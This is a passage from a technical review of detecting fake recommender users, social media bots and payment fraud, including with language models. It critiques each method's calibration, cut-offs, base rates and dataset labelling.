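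The network needs examples of both kinds of user. Zhang and colleagues gave it a set $K$ of known fakes, all labelled 1. They had no verified genuine users, so they labelled every user on the site, the set $U$, as 0, even though some might be fake. The main part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_F=-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u\in K}\log p_u-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\log(1-p_u).$$

The loss is small when the known fakes have probabilities near 1 and the site's users have probabilities near 0. Labelling hidden fakes as genuine does little harm if they resemble the known ones. Suppose 1% of the site's users are fakes and the network can't tell them from the known fakes. The loss averages over each group separately, so the known fakes have a hundred times the total weight of the hidden ones, and the loss is lowest when both known and hidden fakes get a probability of about 0.99.

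A new kind of attack is harder to detect. If its profiles look nothing like the known fakes, they are labelled only 0 in training, and a flexible network could learn to assign them a probability near zero. Discouraging extreme predictions is meant to prevent this, because a hidden fake with a moderate score can still stand out later. The language model is also supposed to help here, since it may represent two fake histories similarly even if the attacks behind them differ.

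Zhang and colleagues use a penalty to discourage extreme predictions, but the printed formula would encourage them. It adds the average of $\log p_u+\log(1-p_u)$ to a loss that training minimises, and that quantity is highest at 0.5 and falls without limit as $p_u$ approaches 0 or 1. The sign is probably a misprint, because the penalty reportedly had its intended effect, separating the two groups more clearly and making the results less variable. With the sign reversed and a penalty weight of 0.5, one of the values used in the experiments, the ideal score for a history unlike any known fake would be 0.25 instead of 0.

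These scores are therefore not calibrated probabilities, and a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 would have no special meaning. A score of 0.25 would be far too high for an ordinary user on a site where 1% of users are fake. The loss also gives the known fakes as much total weight as all the site's users together, as if half of all users were fake.

### A cut-off at the average score

LoRec's cut-off is the mean of $p_u$ over all users of the site, and anyone above it becomes a suspect. This adaptive cut-off moves with the scores as training changes them, and the platform needs no further labelled accounts to set it. If $\mu_n$ is the mean score of the genuine users, $\mu_f$ that of the hidden fakes, and $\gamma$ the number of fakes per genuine user, the cut-off is

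$$\mu_0=\frac{\mu_n+\gamma\mu_f}{1+\gamma}.$$

As long as the site has some fakes and they score higher on average, $\mu_0$ lies between the two means. Zhang and colleagues observed that genuine users' scores are right-skewed, meaning that most are low, with a long tail of higher ones. In such a distribution the mean usually exceeds the median, so fewer than half of the genuine users score above $\mu_n$, and fewer still above $\mu_0$. They assume that fakes' scores are symmetric or left-skewed, so at least half of the fakes score above $\mu_f$, and more above $\mu_0$. A fake is therefore more likely to become a suspect than a genuine user is.

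The guarantee is weak, because the cut-off can meet it while flagging almost half of the genuine users. When fakes are rare, the cut-off is also very close to the genuine mean. With one fake per hundred genuine users, $\mu_n=0.1$ and $\mu_f=0.7$, the cut-off is 0.106. If genuine scores become steadily less common from 0 to 1 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9), about 37% of genuine users score above that. On a site with 10,000 genuine users and 100 fakes, precision would then be just under 3% even if every fake were caught.

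Removing the fakes doesn't solve this. The cut-off would drop to 0.1, and about 39% of the genuine users would be above it. The share can be much smaller if nearly all scores are near zero and a few are high, but somebody is above average whenever scores differ at all, even if the highest score on the site is 0.04.

The assumptions about shape can fail too. Zhang and colleagues cite von Hippel (2005) for the rule that the mean exceeds the median under right skew, but that paper is about exceptions to the rule. For example, the number of adults per household in US survey data is skewed right, yet its mean is below its median. Von Hippel found that exceptions are common when values are discrete and possible when a distribution has several peaks, while beta distributions always follow the rule. Genuine users' scores could easily form two peaks. Suppose 40% of genuine users score 0.02, 58% score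 0.12 and 2% score 0.5. The distribution is right-skewed, but its mean is about 0.09, so 60% of genuine users are above it.

A bad assumption about the fakes would matter more. Zhang and colleagues report that the distribution of fakes' scores varies with the attack, the settings and the stage of training. In a new attack, a fifth of the fakes might look familiar and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.05. Their mean, 0.22, would still be above the genuine mean of 0.1, but the cut-off would flag only 20% of them, compared with about 38% of genuine users under the smooth distribution. The argument also assumes that fakes have the higher mean, which isn't guaranteed because the detector has to produce that difference.

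### Lowering a suspect's influence

LoRec can tolerate so many false alarms because it reweights users instead of deleting suspects. It multiplies each user's contribution to the recommender's training by a weight that starts at 1 and changes during training. The weight is $\sigma(\xi_u)/\sigma(\hat\xi)$, where $\xi_u$ is the user's running coefficient, $\hat\xi$ is its starting value, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. At each update, the coefficient of a user above the mean falls by one point, and the users at or below the mean share the lost points equally.

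With a starting coefficient of 2, chosen here for illustration, one flag lowers a user's weight to 0.83, three in a row to 0.31, and five to 0.05. If the cut-off flags 37% of users each time, every pass restores 0.59 of a point, so two passes more than make up for one flag. A user who is only occasionally above the mean therefore keeps most of their influence.

If $P$ is the share of all users flagged at an update, and $f$ is the chance that a particular user is among them, the expected change in that user's coefficient simplifies to

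$$\frac{P-f}{1-P}.$$

Users lose influence if they are flagged more often than average. In the example with $\mu_f=0.7$, if the cut-off flags 90% of the fakes, their coefficients fall by an average of 0.84 per update, while those of genuine users rise by 0.008. (The inequalities in the published proposition are the wrong way round, but its proof gives this direction.)

These are averages over each group. The proof treats scores as independent draws, but in practice the same people may score high every time. A genuine user with unusual tastes who scores above the mean at every update loses influence as fast as a fake does. This is much less serious than a wrongful ban, because they keep their account, but the recommender learns less from them and may give worse recommendations to people like them.

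Recommendation quality held up on average, although it could still have fallen for a minority of users. On MIND, the news dataset that SemanticShield also used, the top ten recommendations included the item a user chose next 11.289% of the time without attack or defence, and 11.327% once LoRec was added. Under the Bandwagon attack, the figure was 11.122% without a defence, 11.183% with LoRec and 10.914% with LLM4Dec.

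### How much of the protection came from Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues mainly measured an attack's success by the target-item hit rate, which is the percentage of genuine users whose top 50 recommendations include the promoted item, excluding users who had already interacted with it. A lower rate is better because it means the attack reached a smaller share of these users. The attackers promoted five very unpopular items, which appeared in nobody's top 50 before the attack. The table shows the results for Games, a set of Amazon reviews from 61,521 users, with SASRec, a widely used sequential recommender.

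| Target-item hit rate, % | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.889 | 0.904 | 0.458 | 0.858 |
| GraphRfi | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.506 | 0.950 |
| LLM4Dec | 0.303 | 0.235 | 0.319 | 0.432 |
| LoRec | 0.068 | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.080 |

Under the Random attack, each promoted item reached about 550 users without a defence, 190 with LLM4Dec and 40 with LoRec. GraphRfi, an older detector trained on the same known fakes, hardly helped against Random and Bandwagon and made things slightly worse against DP and Rev, two attacks that optimise their fake profiles. So Llama 2's response to a history seems to contain useful information about whether the user is fake. But LLM4Dec did not beat the older defences everywhere. Against Bandwagon on MIND, the hit rate was 0.219% with LLM4Dec, 0.206% with GraphRfi and 0.012% with LoRec.

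The hit rates also depend heavily on the recommender. Without any defence, replacing SASRec with another model, FMLPRec, cut the Bandwagon hit rate on Games from 0.904% to 0.228%, about as much as adding LLM4Dec to SASRec did.

LLM4Dec was trained on known fakes, so it isn't a zero-shot auditor. These fakes were Bandwagon profiles equal in number to 10% of the site's users, or more than 6,000 on Games. LLM4Dec cut the hit rate by 74% under Bandwagon but by only 30% under DP, and the training labels probably account for part of that difference. Its success against Random, DP and Rev suggests that what it learned carries over to attacks outside the training data.

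Even without Llama 2, LoRec did better than all the older defences on Games and Amazon's Arts data. Adding the model back helped more against DP than against Bandwagon, which fits the idea that its knowledge matters most when the labels don't cover the attack. Larger versions of Llama 2 also tended to protect better. This could be because they contain more knowledge, but they also produce longer internal representations, which give the trained network more input.

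Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the prompt needed to ask about fraud. If a neutral prompt that only listed the items had worked equally well, the useful information would lie in the model's general representation of the items, not in anything like a judgment of the user. They also report no detection or false alarm rates, and the hit rate doesn't show whether an attack failed because the system found most of the fakes or because it reduced the weight of the few that mattered.

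None of this shows what Llama 2 would have answered. The trained network could have found a pattern that separates fake users from genuine ones even if the model's written answers were no better than guesses. According to work cited in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a model's internal state can contain signals of truthfulness that do not appear in its text.

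*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* offers a more direct comparison, using questions about future events. When the forecasting model stated a probability of 0.93, its answer was correct only 70% of the time. When it stated 0.75, its answer was correct 44% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal state, had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes similar probes for language models that judge answers. But a probe has to be trained on cases whose outcome is known, and it needs access to the model's internal state, so a platform that can only exchange text with a model cannot use one.

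## Social media accounts: judging whether an account is a bot

On social media, the usual question is whether an account is a bot, meaning that software runs it instead of a person. This differs slightly from asking whether the account is genuine, since some bots are harmless and openly automated. The task is still similar, but the auditor has more information than a list of films. An account has a profile, posts and links to other accounts, and a program can write all of these out as text.

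In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) asked three language models whether accounts on Twitter (now X) were bots. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, all now several generations old. The test accounts came from two public datasets, 1,183 from TwiBot-20 and 340 from TwiBot-22.

### Five prompts and a vote

Each model judged an account through five different prompts.

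- The profile prompt lists the number of followers, accounts followed and tweets, the years active, and whether the account has a verified badge.
- The text prompt contains something the user wrote. A search program finds similar texts from labelled accounts and adds them as examples. The method as described judges each post separately and takes a majority, although the printed template uses the account's self-description instead of a post.
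- A third prompt combines the profile with the text.
- Two more prompts add up to five followers and five followed accounts, each with its own profile and description. One lists them in random order. The other starts with those whose posts are most similar to the target's and tells the model so.

In all five templates, the model must give the label before the explanation, so the explanation can't influence the label. SemanticShield uses the reverse order. Each prompt gets one vote, and the majority decides. The votes are far from independent, because the same self-description appears in four of the five prompts. Voting can even lower accuracy. With Llama 2 on TwiBot-20, the majority vote classified 66.1% of accounts correctly, compared with 72.7% for the profile prompt alone.

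These prompts normally include 16 labelled examples, and Feng and colleagues found that performance rose steadily as the number of examples increased from zero to 16. The follower prompts also include a label for each neighbouring account, so a platform would need to have judged those accounts already.

### Prompting against training

As an alternative to prompting, Feng and colleagues used instruction tuning, which means training the model further on instructions paired with inputs and correct answers. They used 1,000 labelled accounts from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of accounts judged correctly. Going by the published error rates, always answering "bot" would score about 54% on TwiBot-20 and 50% on TwiBot-22.

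| | TwiBot-20, prompted | TwiBot-20, tuned | TwiBot-22, prompted | TwiBot-22, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, five votes | 60.9 | 80.4 | 58.2 | 67.1 |
| ChatGPT, profile prompt only | 76.6 | 81.2 | 65.9 | 72.4 |

With tuning and all five votes, ChatGPT classified 89.9% of accounts correctly on TwiBot-20 and 76.9% on TwiBot-22. On both datasets it beat the best older detector on F1, which combines precision $P$ and detection rate $D$ as $2PD/(P+D)$. Tuning used 1,000 labelled accounts, while the older detectors had trained on about 8,000 for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22. The lead on TwiBot-22 is less secure than the percentages suggest, because the test had only 340 accounts. ChatGPT classified just 13 more of them correctly than BotPercent, the older detector with the best F1 on that dataset, which got 73.1% right.

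Feng and colleagues measured calibration only for the tuned ChatGPT models, using the token probability of the label. They did not measure it for prompted models or for confidence scores that a model writes in its answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) was around 0.2, which they call moderate, though it is too high for a platform to treat the scores as reliable probabilities. ECE rose by 28% on average when a language model altered the bots' posts and connections to make them look human.

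### Prompt-only tests from 2026

Few evaluations from 2025 or 2026 report both precision and detection rate for a model that judged real accounts using only a prompt. One is *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* by La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026). They ran the code from Feng and colleagues on TwiBot-20 with four newer open-weight models, first with no examples and then with four. They don't report false alarm rates, but their other figures are consistent with a test set of 54% bots, so the rates can be calculated.

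| TwiBot-20, % | Detection rate, no examples | False alarm rate, no examples | Precision, no examples | Detection rate, four examples | False alarm rate, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0 | 34 | 57.0 | 33.0 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8 | 6 | 82.5 | 33.3 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3 | 14 | 71.0 | 30.1 | 28 |
| Mistral 24B | 51.7 | 22 | 73.2 | 61.5 | 27 |

Without examples, the larger Llama model rarely labelled an account a bot, much as the GPT-5 baseline missed most altered product texts. Four examples raised its detection rate and its false alarm rate by about 10 percentage points each. The examples seem to have made it more likely to answer "bot" without making it much better at telling bots from people. With examples, Mistral 24B improved slightly and the two small models got worse.

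If there were one bot per hundred genuine users, the same rates would give Llama 3.1 70B a precision of about 4% instead of 82.5%, and the other three models a precision between 1% and 2.5%.

La Gatta and colleagues also used data from a five-day live experiment, in which human participants used a purpose-built social network with 80 bots. The program controlling the bots had learned to spread messages while avoiding an automatic detector. About half of the accounts in the comparison were bots, and the prompts included labelled examples. Mistral 24B flagged 95% of the bots, but its precision was 51.3%, the same as calling every account a bot. It must therefore have flagged about 95% of the humans too. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 47.5% of the bots with a precision of 49.4%, slightly worse than picking accounts at random. Training that Llama model on labelled accounts from the experiment raised its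 F1 from 0.48 to 0.75, so the records contained usable evidence.

Zhao and Qi (2026) report the other evaluation in *MAG-Bot*, but don't name the model they prompted. Their program compiled a dossier on each TwiBot-22 account, with the profile, statistics on activity and language, and up to 20 recent tweets. They then used a single zero-shot prompt to ask the model for a verdict, its confidence, the evidence and its reasoning. With the first version of the prompt, the model caught no bots in a trial of 20 accounts. With a revision that encouraged it to add up weak signs, it caught seven of twelve bots.

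On the full test of 421 bots and 164 humans, the revised prompt had a detection rate of 59.9% and a precision of 77.3%, so it correctly flagged 252 bots and wrongly flagged 74 humans, a false alarm rate of 45%. It judged 58.5% of accounts correctly, while calling every account a bot would have scored 72.0%.

Zhao and Qi then used three separate prompts to examine behaviour, language and context, and a fourth to give a verdict based only on the three reports. This system, MAG-Bot, raised the detection rate to 82.9% but used about 2.7 times as many tokens. The published figures imply that it also flagged at least 60% of the humans, up from 45%, so a good part of the gain probably comes from a tendency to predict more bots. Zhao and Qi describe the gain as better recall, not simply such a tendency. MAG-Bot's accuracy of 70.2% is still lower than if it had called every account a bot.

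### Labels that may be wrong

One account labelled a bot, which the single prompt classified as human with a confidence of 0.88, looked like an academic who seldom tweeted. Its few posts thanked a colleague and announced a paper. Zhao and Qi count this as a failure caused by relying on a coherent persona. From the details they print, the account could just as easily belong to a real academic, and the label could be wrong. They revised one of MAG-Bot's prompts to tell the model to be more suspicious of narrow academic and professional identities. If labels like this one are wrong, that revision makes the system more likely to classify real academics as bots.

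Researchers outside a social media company usually can't find out who runs an account, so most datasets rely on people looking at profiles. For *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), 315 annotators each labelled 1,000 accounts, and their agreement averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trained detectors and human checkers can also disagree. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of false news on Twitter, used the detector Botometer to look for bots among very active sharers. Botometer scored 272 accounts above 0.4, close to the cut-offs most researchers use, but a manual check found only 11 that looked like bots. Either Botometer raised many false alarms or the manual check missed many bots.

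*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) used very simple classifiers to show that the way researchers collect accounts also causes problems. On TwiBot-20, checking only for a verified badge gave the right answer 82% of the time. The dataset's creators had started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In another popular dataset, a single question classified 98% of accounts correctly. Every genuine user in that dataset had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the accounts came from a project on natural disasters.

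On TwiBot-20, the badge rule beats every prompted model described above, including ChatGPT with the badge in its prompt, and does about as well as ChatGPT did after tuning on profiles. So part of what ChatGPT learned from tuning may have been how TwiBot-20 was put together. A classifier that Hays and colleagues trained on all their other datasets was 52% accurate on TwiBot-20. BotBuster, a trained detector that La Gatta and colleagues used for comparison, fell from 82% on TwiBot-20 to 56% in the live experiment.

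This makes the poor results for prompting harder to interpret. A zero-shot auditor hasn't learned a dataset's quirks, so a comparison on that dataset favours trained detectors. A platform would care more about performance on its own accounts. But prompting did no better than chance in the live experiment, where the bots were known and there was no shared collection method to exploit.

Old datasets can also inflate a language model's score, because its training data may include the test accounts' tweets or discussions of them. If it also includes the labels, the model could reproduce them without assessing the accounts. The risk varies by dataset, because the full TwiBot labels require an application while some smaller labelled collections are freely available on GitHub. The prompted models' low scores suggest that memorisation didn't help them much, though a newer model trained on more of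 the web might have memorised more.

### When the text no longer gives bots away

Both TwiBot datasets predate the spread of bots that write with modern language models. Older campaigns often repeated the same message across many accounts, but as *TeleTwin* (2026) points out, language models can give every account its own paraphrase or translation at no extra cost. They can also make fake profiles on recommender sites more fluent. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), detectors performed close to chance on social media posts written by a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on such posts.

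Fluent text may still differ from what people write. Ng, Carley and colleagues (*Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, 2026) simulated networks of bots powered by language models and found that their language and connections differed from those of real people and existing bots. These differences may help detection, but an operator could change a bot's language more easily than the account's history.

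In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested how well an account's history alone can identify bots. The data covered 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One classifier used 24 features from the account record, including the account's age, ratio of accounts followed to followers, daily activity and name structure. Another used 12 simple features of the self-description and one sampled tweet, such as length and number of links. AUROC for separating bots from humans was 0.977 with the account record, 0.830 with the text and 0.981 with both.

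Katyal then altered the bots' tweets so that their links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters resembled those of human tweets. On the held-out accounts, the text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. Replacing its text features with values from human accounts lowered the AUROC to 0.466, which is below chance. The account-record classifier stayed at 0.981 because neither change affected the data it used. The test did not include a language model.

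The large gap between the two classifiers probably overstates the advantage of account history. A language model could learn far more from twenty tweets than a classifier can by counting links in one. The labels came from people reviewing profiles, who may well have relied on some of the same features as the classifier that used account history. The human accounts in the data were also unusual. Nearly half had a verified badge, compared with about 1% of the bots, and a typical human account had thousands of followers. The data are from 2017 and 2018, before X began selling verification.

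Prompting a model with an account's profile doesn't consistently work better than prompting it with the account's text. ChatGPT classified 76.6% of TwiBot-20 accounts correctly from the profile prompt and 56.6% from the text prompt, but on TwiBot-22 the F1 scores were close, at 0.70 for the profile prompt and 0.68 for the text prompt. The verification badge may explain why the results differ between the datasets.

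At a cut-off of 0.5, Katyal's account-record classifier caught 88% of the bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the genuine users. With one bot per hundred genuine users, its precision would be about 21%. The prompted models' precision would be much lower, but the classifier was trained on labelled accounts from the same collection.

The order of a user's actions could be another durable signal. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) wrote each account's history as a string of letters for original posts, reposts and replies, then measured how much a standard compression program shrank it. Strings from repetitive accounts shrink more. The paper's trained detector combined this measure with profile data, the tweets and the output of two detectors of machine-written text. It was more than 97% accurate on two public datasets of bots that use language models, one of real accounts and one simulated.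 However, the human accounts in the real dataset came from four older collections, so the detector may have learned to tell collections apart instead of bots from humans, the problem that Hays and colleagues found elsewhere.

Account age is hard to forge, but people can buy old accounts with believable histories. Katyal suggests looking instead for a sudden change, such as six years of quiet posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. A language model could do this if the prompt included dated posts. The profile prompt from Feng and colleagues gives only the number of years the account has been active, which would make a bought account look more trustworthy.

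## Payment records: the same kind of score on numerical data

Social media accounts contain text for a language model to judge, but a payment record may be little more than a row of numbers. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, tested six open-weight language models on such records. They used a score from 1 to 5, much like the one that SemanticShield's untrained auditor gave recommender users. The scale is reversed, so 5 means most likely fraud, and a score of 4 or more counts as fraud. Both systems therefore flag the two most suspicious scores and let the middle score pass.

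The larger difference is that each prompt describes a single transaction, so the model judges a payment rather than a user. A thief with a stolen card makes a fraudulent payment on a genuine customer's account, and the prompt lists no earlier purchases to compare it with. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about auditors that read a user's whole history.

### Four datasets and a short prompt

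| Dataset | Records | Fields | Fraud share | Frauds among 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | real European card payments, 2013 | 30, of which 28 are anonymised | 0.17% | about 14 |
| CCFRAUD | simulated card data | 7, readable | 6.0% | about 480 |
| IEEE-CIS | real payments | 393, largely anonymised | 3.5% | about 280 |
| PaySim | simulated mobile payments | 8, readable | 0.13% | 13 |

Tan and colleagues tested on 8,000 randomly chosen transactions from each dataset and kept the original share of fraud. This makes the tests more realistic than balanced ones but leaves very few frauds in two of the samples. On PaySim, detecting one more or one fewer fraud changes the detection rate by almost 8 percentage points. Another weakness of PaySim, according to its documentation, is that the account balances before and after a payment can reveal whether it is fraudulent.

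CCFRAUD is a partial exception to the rule about units. Its seven fields describe a client, including gender, credit limit and number of international transactions. This is closer to a user's record, though it is a summary rather than a list of actions.

The prompt gives the model the role of a "helpful financial expert" and requests a score for the probability of fraud, with a brief explanation. It defines only the two ends of the scale. It leaves out how rare fraud is, what a normal payment looks like, and that a score of 4 will count as fraud. For CCFRAUD and PaySim, the program writes the values into sentences with readable names. For the other two datasets, it lists the values under labels such as V14 and C13.

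On CCF and IEEE-CIS, the prompt includes only ten fields. Tan and colleagues chose them by training a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on labelled transactions and keeping the fields it relied on most. So even the prompts without labelled examples depended partly on labels. The selection may also have done some harm, because a field such as C13, which was chosen for IEEE-CIS, can be very useful to a trained classifier but mean nothing to a language model.

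### One cut-off, opposite results

The table shows what happened when the models saw only the transaction itself. Each cell gives the detection rate and the precision, in percent.

| | CCF | CCFRAUD | IEEE-CIS | PaySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0 / 0 | 80 / 7 | 5 / 3 | 46 / 0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 85 / 1 | 99 / 6 | 77 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 7 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 1 / 1 | 100 / 0 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 43 / 0 | 99 / 6 | 5 / 2 | 100 / 0 |
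| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 / 1 | 83 / 7 | 3 / 3 | 61 / 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64 / 1 | 77 / 8 | 8 / 3 | 100 / 0 |

Flagging transactions at random gives a precision equal to the share of transactions that are fraudulent, which is 6% on CCFRAUD and 3.5% on IEEE-CIS. None of the models did much better. On PaySim, four of the six models caught all 13 frauds, but their precision rounds to zero because they also flagged thousands of genuine payments.

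Tan and colleagues don't report false alarm rates, but another of their measures makes it possible to estimate them. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With $b$ for the base rate, $D$ for the detection rate, $F$ for the false alarm rate and $a$ for the share of all transactions flagged, it equals

$$\text{MCC}=(D-F)\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

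On PaySim, Qwen3-Next-80B had a detection rate of 100% and an MCC that rounds to 0.00, so it must have flagged more than 98% of the genuine payments. The same calculation gives between 88% and 98% for the two Gemma models.

The problem is clearest with Gemma 3-12B, which flagged about 83% of the genuine records on CCFRAUD but only about 4% on IEEE-CIS. Its detection rate also fell, from 97% to 1%. Qwen3-14B likewise found 80% of the frauds on CCFRAUD but only 5% (about 14 of 280) on IEEE-CIS, where it also flagged roughly 450 genuine payments. The prompt's instructions and the cut-off were the same each time.

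This can happen because a score of 4 isn't tied to any particular chance of fraud. The model rates how alarming each record looks without other payments to compare it with. A PaySim record lists a transfer and the balances on both sides, and if a balance drops to zero, a model may well score the record 4. An IEEE-CIS record might show only a small sum, a Gmail address and a string of codes, which offer little basis for a score above 2. If most genuine records on one site score 4 or 5 and most frauds on another score 1 to 3, a cut-off of 4 wrongly flags most genuine records on the first and misses most frauds on the second. Tan and colleagues do not publish the spread of the scores, so this explanation remains a likely guess.

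A different cut-off for each dataset would have helped only if the frauds tended to score higher than the genuine payments. The study reports no AUROC, so some models may have ranked the PaySim payments reasonably well but scored them all too high. A different cut-off is less likely to have helped on IEEE-CIS, where Gemma 3-12B flagged genuine payments more often than fraudulent ones.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, found the same difficulty with much more readable data. The data were online orders with product names, addresses, email details and linked earlier orders. Of the 5,000 test orders, 9.6% were fraudulent. Eleven general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered yes or no to whether each order was fraudulent. Their precision was between 9% and 11%, again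 close to the base rate, and their false alarm rates ranged from 20% to 79%.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "calibration gap", meaning that the models identify the right warning signs but have not learned how much weight to give each. But the detection rate was never more than 7 points above the false alarm rate, and for two models it was lower. A badly placed cut-off alone would not explain this, because the models would still have flagged frauds much more often than genuine orders. They could barely tell the two kinds of order apart, wherever the cut-off was set. The orders did contain usable evidence, because training on 4,900 labelled orders brought Qwen3-8B to a detection rate of 43% with a false alarm rate of 10%.

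The failure is milder where the unwanted outcome is common. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026), 22% of 2,000 credit clients had defaulted. A directly prompted model flagged about 20% of clients and caught 47% of defaulters. This was more than any trained classifier caught, but the model ranked clients less well than the classifiers did.

### What labelled cases add

Tan and colleagues trained three tabular models, which classify data arranged in rows and columns. Random Forest and XGBoost combine decision trees, and TabM is a neural network. All three learned from the labelled transactions outside the test and validation samples, using every available field. TabM caught 76% of the IEEE-CIS frauds with a precision of 88%, and 11 of the 13 PaySim frauds with no false alarms.

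FinFRE-RAG, the study's main proposal, gives the language model some of those labelled transactions without training it. For each new payment, a program looks for past transactions that match it on categories such as card type, applying the most important categories first and stopping before no transactions are left. From those that remain, it picks the 20 with the most similar numerical values. The prompt lists them, each followed by "It is a fraud" or "It is not a fraud", and ends with the new payment.

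The next table gives the MCC for the language models with retrieved cases and for the tabular models. Without retrieved cases, no language model had an MCC above 0.09 on any dataset.

| MCC | CCF | CCFRAUD | IEEE-CIS | PaySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, with cases | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, with cases | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3-12B, with cases | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
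| Gemma 3-27B, with cases | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with cases | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with cases | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Random Forest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

On IEEE-CIS, the F1 of Gemma 3-12B rose from 0.01 to 0.59. It caught about 165 of the 280 frauds, up from about 3, with around 115 false alarms. Several language models beat Random Forest on IEEE-CIS and matched or beat both tree models on CCFRAUD, but none beat TabM on any dataset.

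However, this is no longer a zero-shot method. The prompt contains 20 labelled examples retrieved from a pool of labelled transactions, about 580,000 of them for IEEE-CIS. A platform with that many labels could train TabM instead. With retrieval, it could still add new cases without retraining and get an explanation with each score. But retrieval would not help a platform that wanted an auditor because it had no labelled accounts.

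Labelled cases changed the verdict on one IEEE-CIS fraud, a credit-card payment of about $12 with a Gmail address, a missing billing field and a value of 3 in a field called C1. Without the cases, GPT-OSS-20B gave it a 2. Its explanation described small payments as typical of legitimate purchases, Gmail as a reputable provider and the missing field as only a weak warning sign. With the cases, the model gave it a 4, because most of the retrieved Gmail and credit-card payments with a C1 of at least 2 were frauds.

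The first explanation is sensible general knowledge but useless here. The second uses a pattern in the data that the model could not have inferred from the name C1. Tan and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the cases lead a model to the right answer for a good reason.

### Copying the majority

Sometimes the model seems to do little more than count the labels on the retrieved cases. On PaySim, all six models caught exactly 11 of the 13 frauds once they had those cases. Tan and colleagues found that every case retrieved for those 11 payments was a fraud, while every case retrieved for the other two was genuine. A program that took a vote among the 20 retrieved cases would have caught the same 11.

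The models differed in how many false alarms they raised on PaySim, with about six for Gemma 3-27B and about 200 for Qwen3-Next-80B. According to Tan and colleagues, the Gemma models rely heavily on the share of frauds among the retrieved cases, which works well when similar transactions nearly always have the same label. Models that reason at length sometimes give too much weight to harmless differences between the new payment and the old ones. Gemma lost its advantage on IEEE-CIS, where the retrieved cases are more mixed.

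Tan and colleagues did not compare their results with a simple vote among the retrieved cases, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the language model and how much from the search program. This also matters for new kinds of fraud. If an attack resembles nothing in the labelled pool, the most similar past payments will probably be genuine, and a model that copies the majority will label the attack genuine too.

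### Five points or yes and no

Tan and colleagues also compared the 5-point score with a plain yes-or-no verdict on three of the models. The prompts included retrieved cases, so the comparison doesn't show which format is better for a zero-shot auditor. Each cell gives the MCC for the 5-point score, then for the yes-or-no verdict.

| MCC, 5-point / yes or no | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
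|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.18 |
| CCFRAUD | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.37 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.40 |
| PaySim | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.72 / 0.34 | 0.28 / 0.26 |

The 5-point score did better than a yes-or-no answer in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions were with Qwen3-14B, which did much better with yes or no on CCF and very slightly better on CCFRAUD. The CCF results rest on about 14 frauds, so Qwen3-14B's result there and Gemma's large gain from the 5-point score may both be partly luck.

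Tan and colleagues suggest that a score lets the model express uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer would hide. That is plausible, but the two formats may also differ in how readily they flag a payment as fraud. An unsure model can give a payment a 3, which is below the cut-off of 4, whereas a model that has to choose may well answer "yes". Gemma's PaySim results fit this explanation. If it still caught 11 of the 13 frauds when answering yes or no, its F1 of 0.26 implies about 60 false alarms, compared with about 7 under the 5-point score. The longer scale may have helped there mainly because a cut-off of 4 is stricter than "yes".

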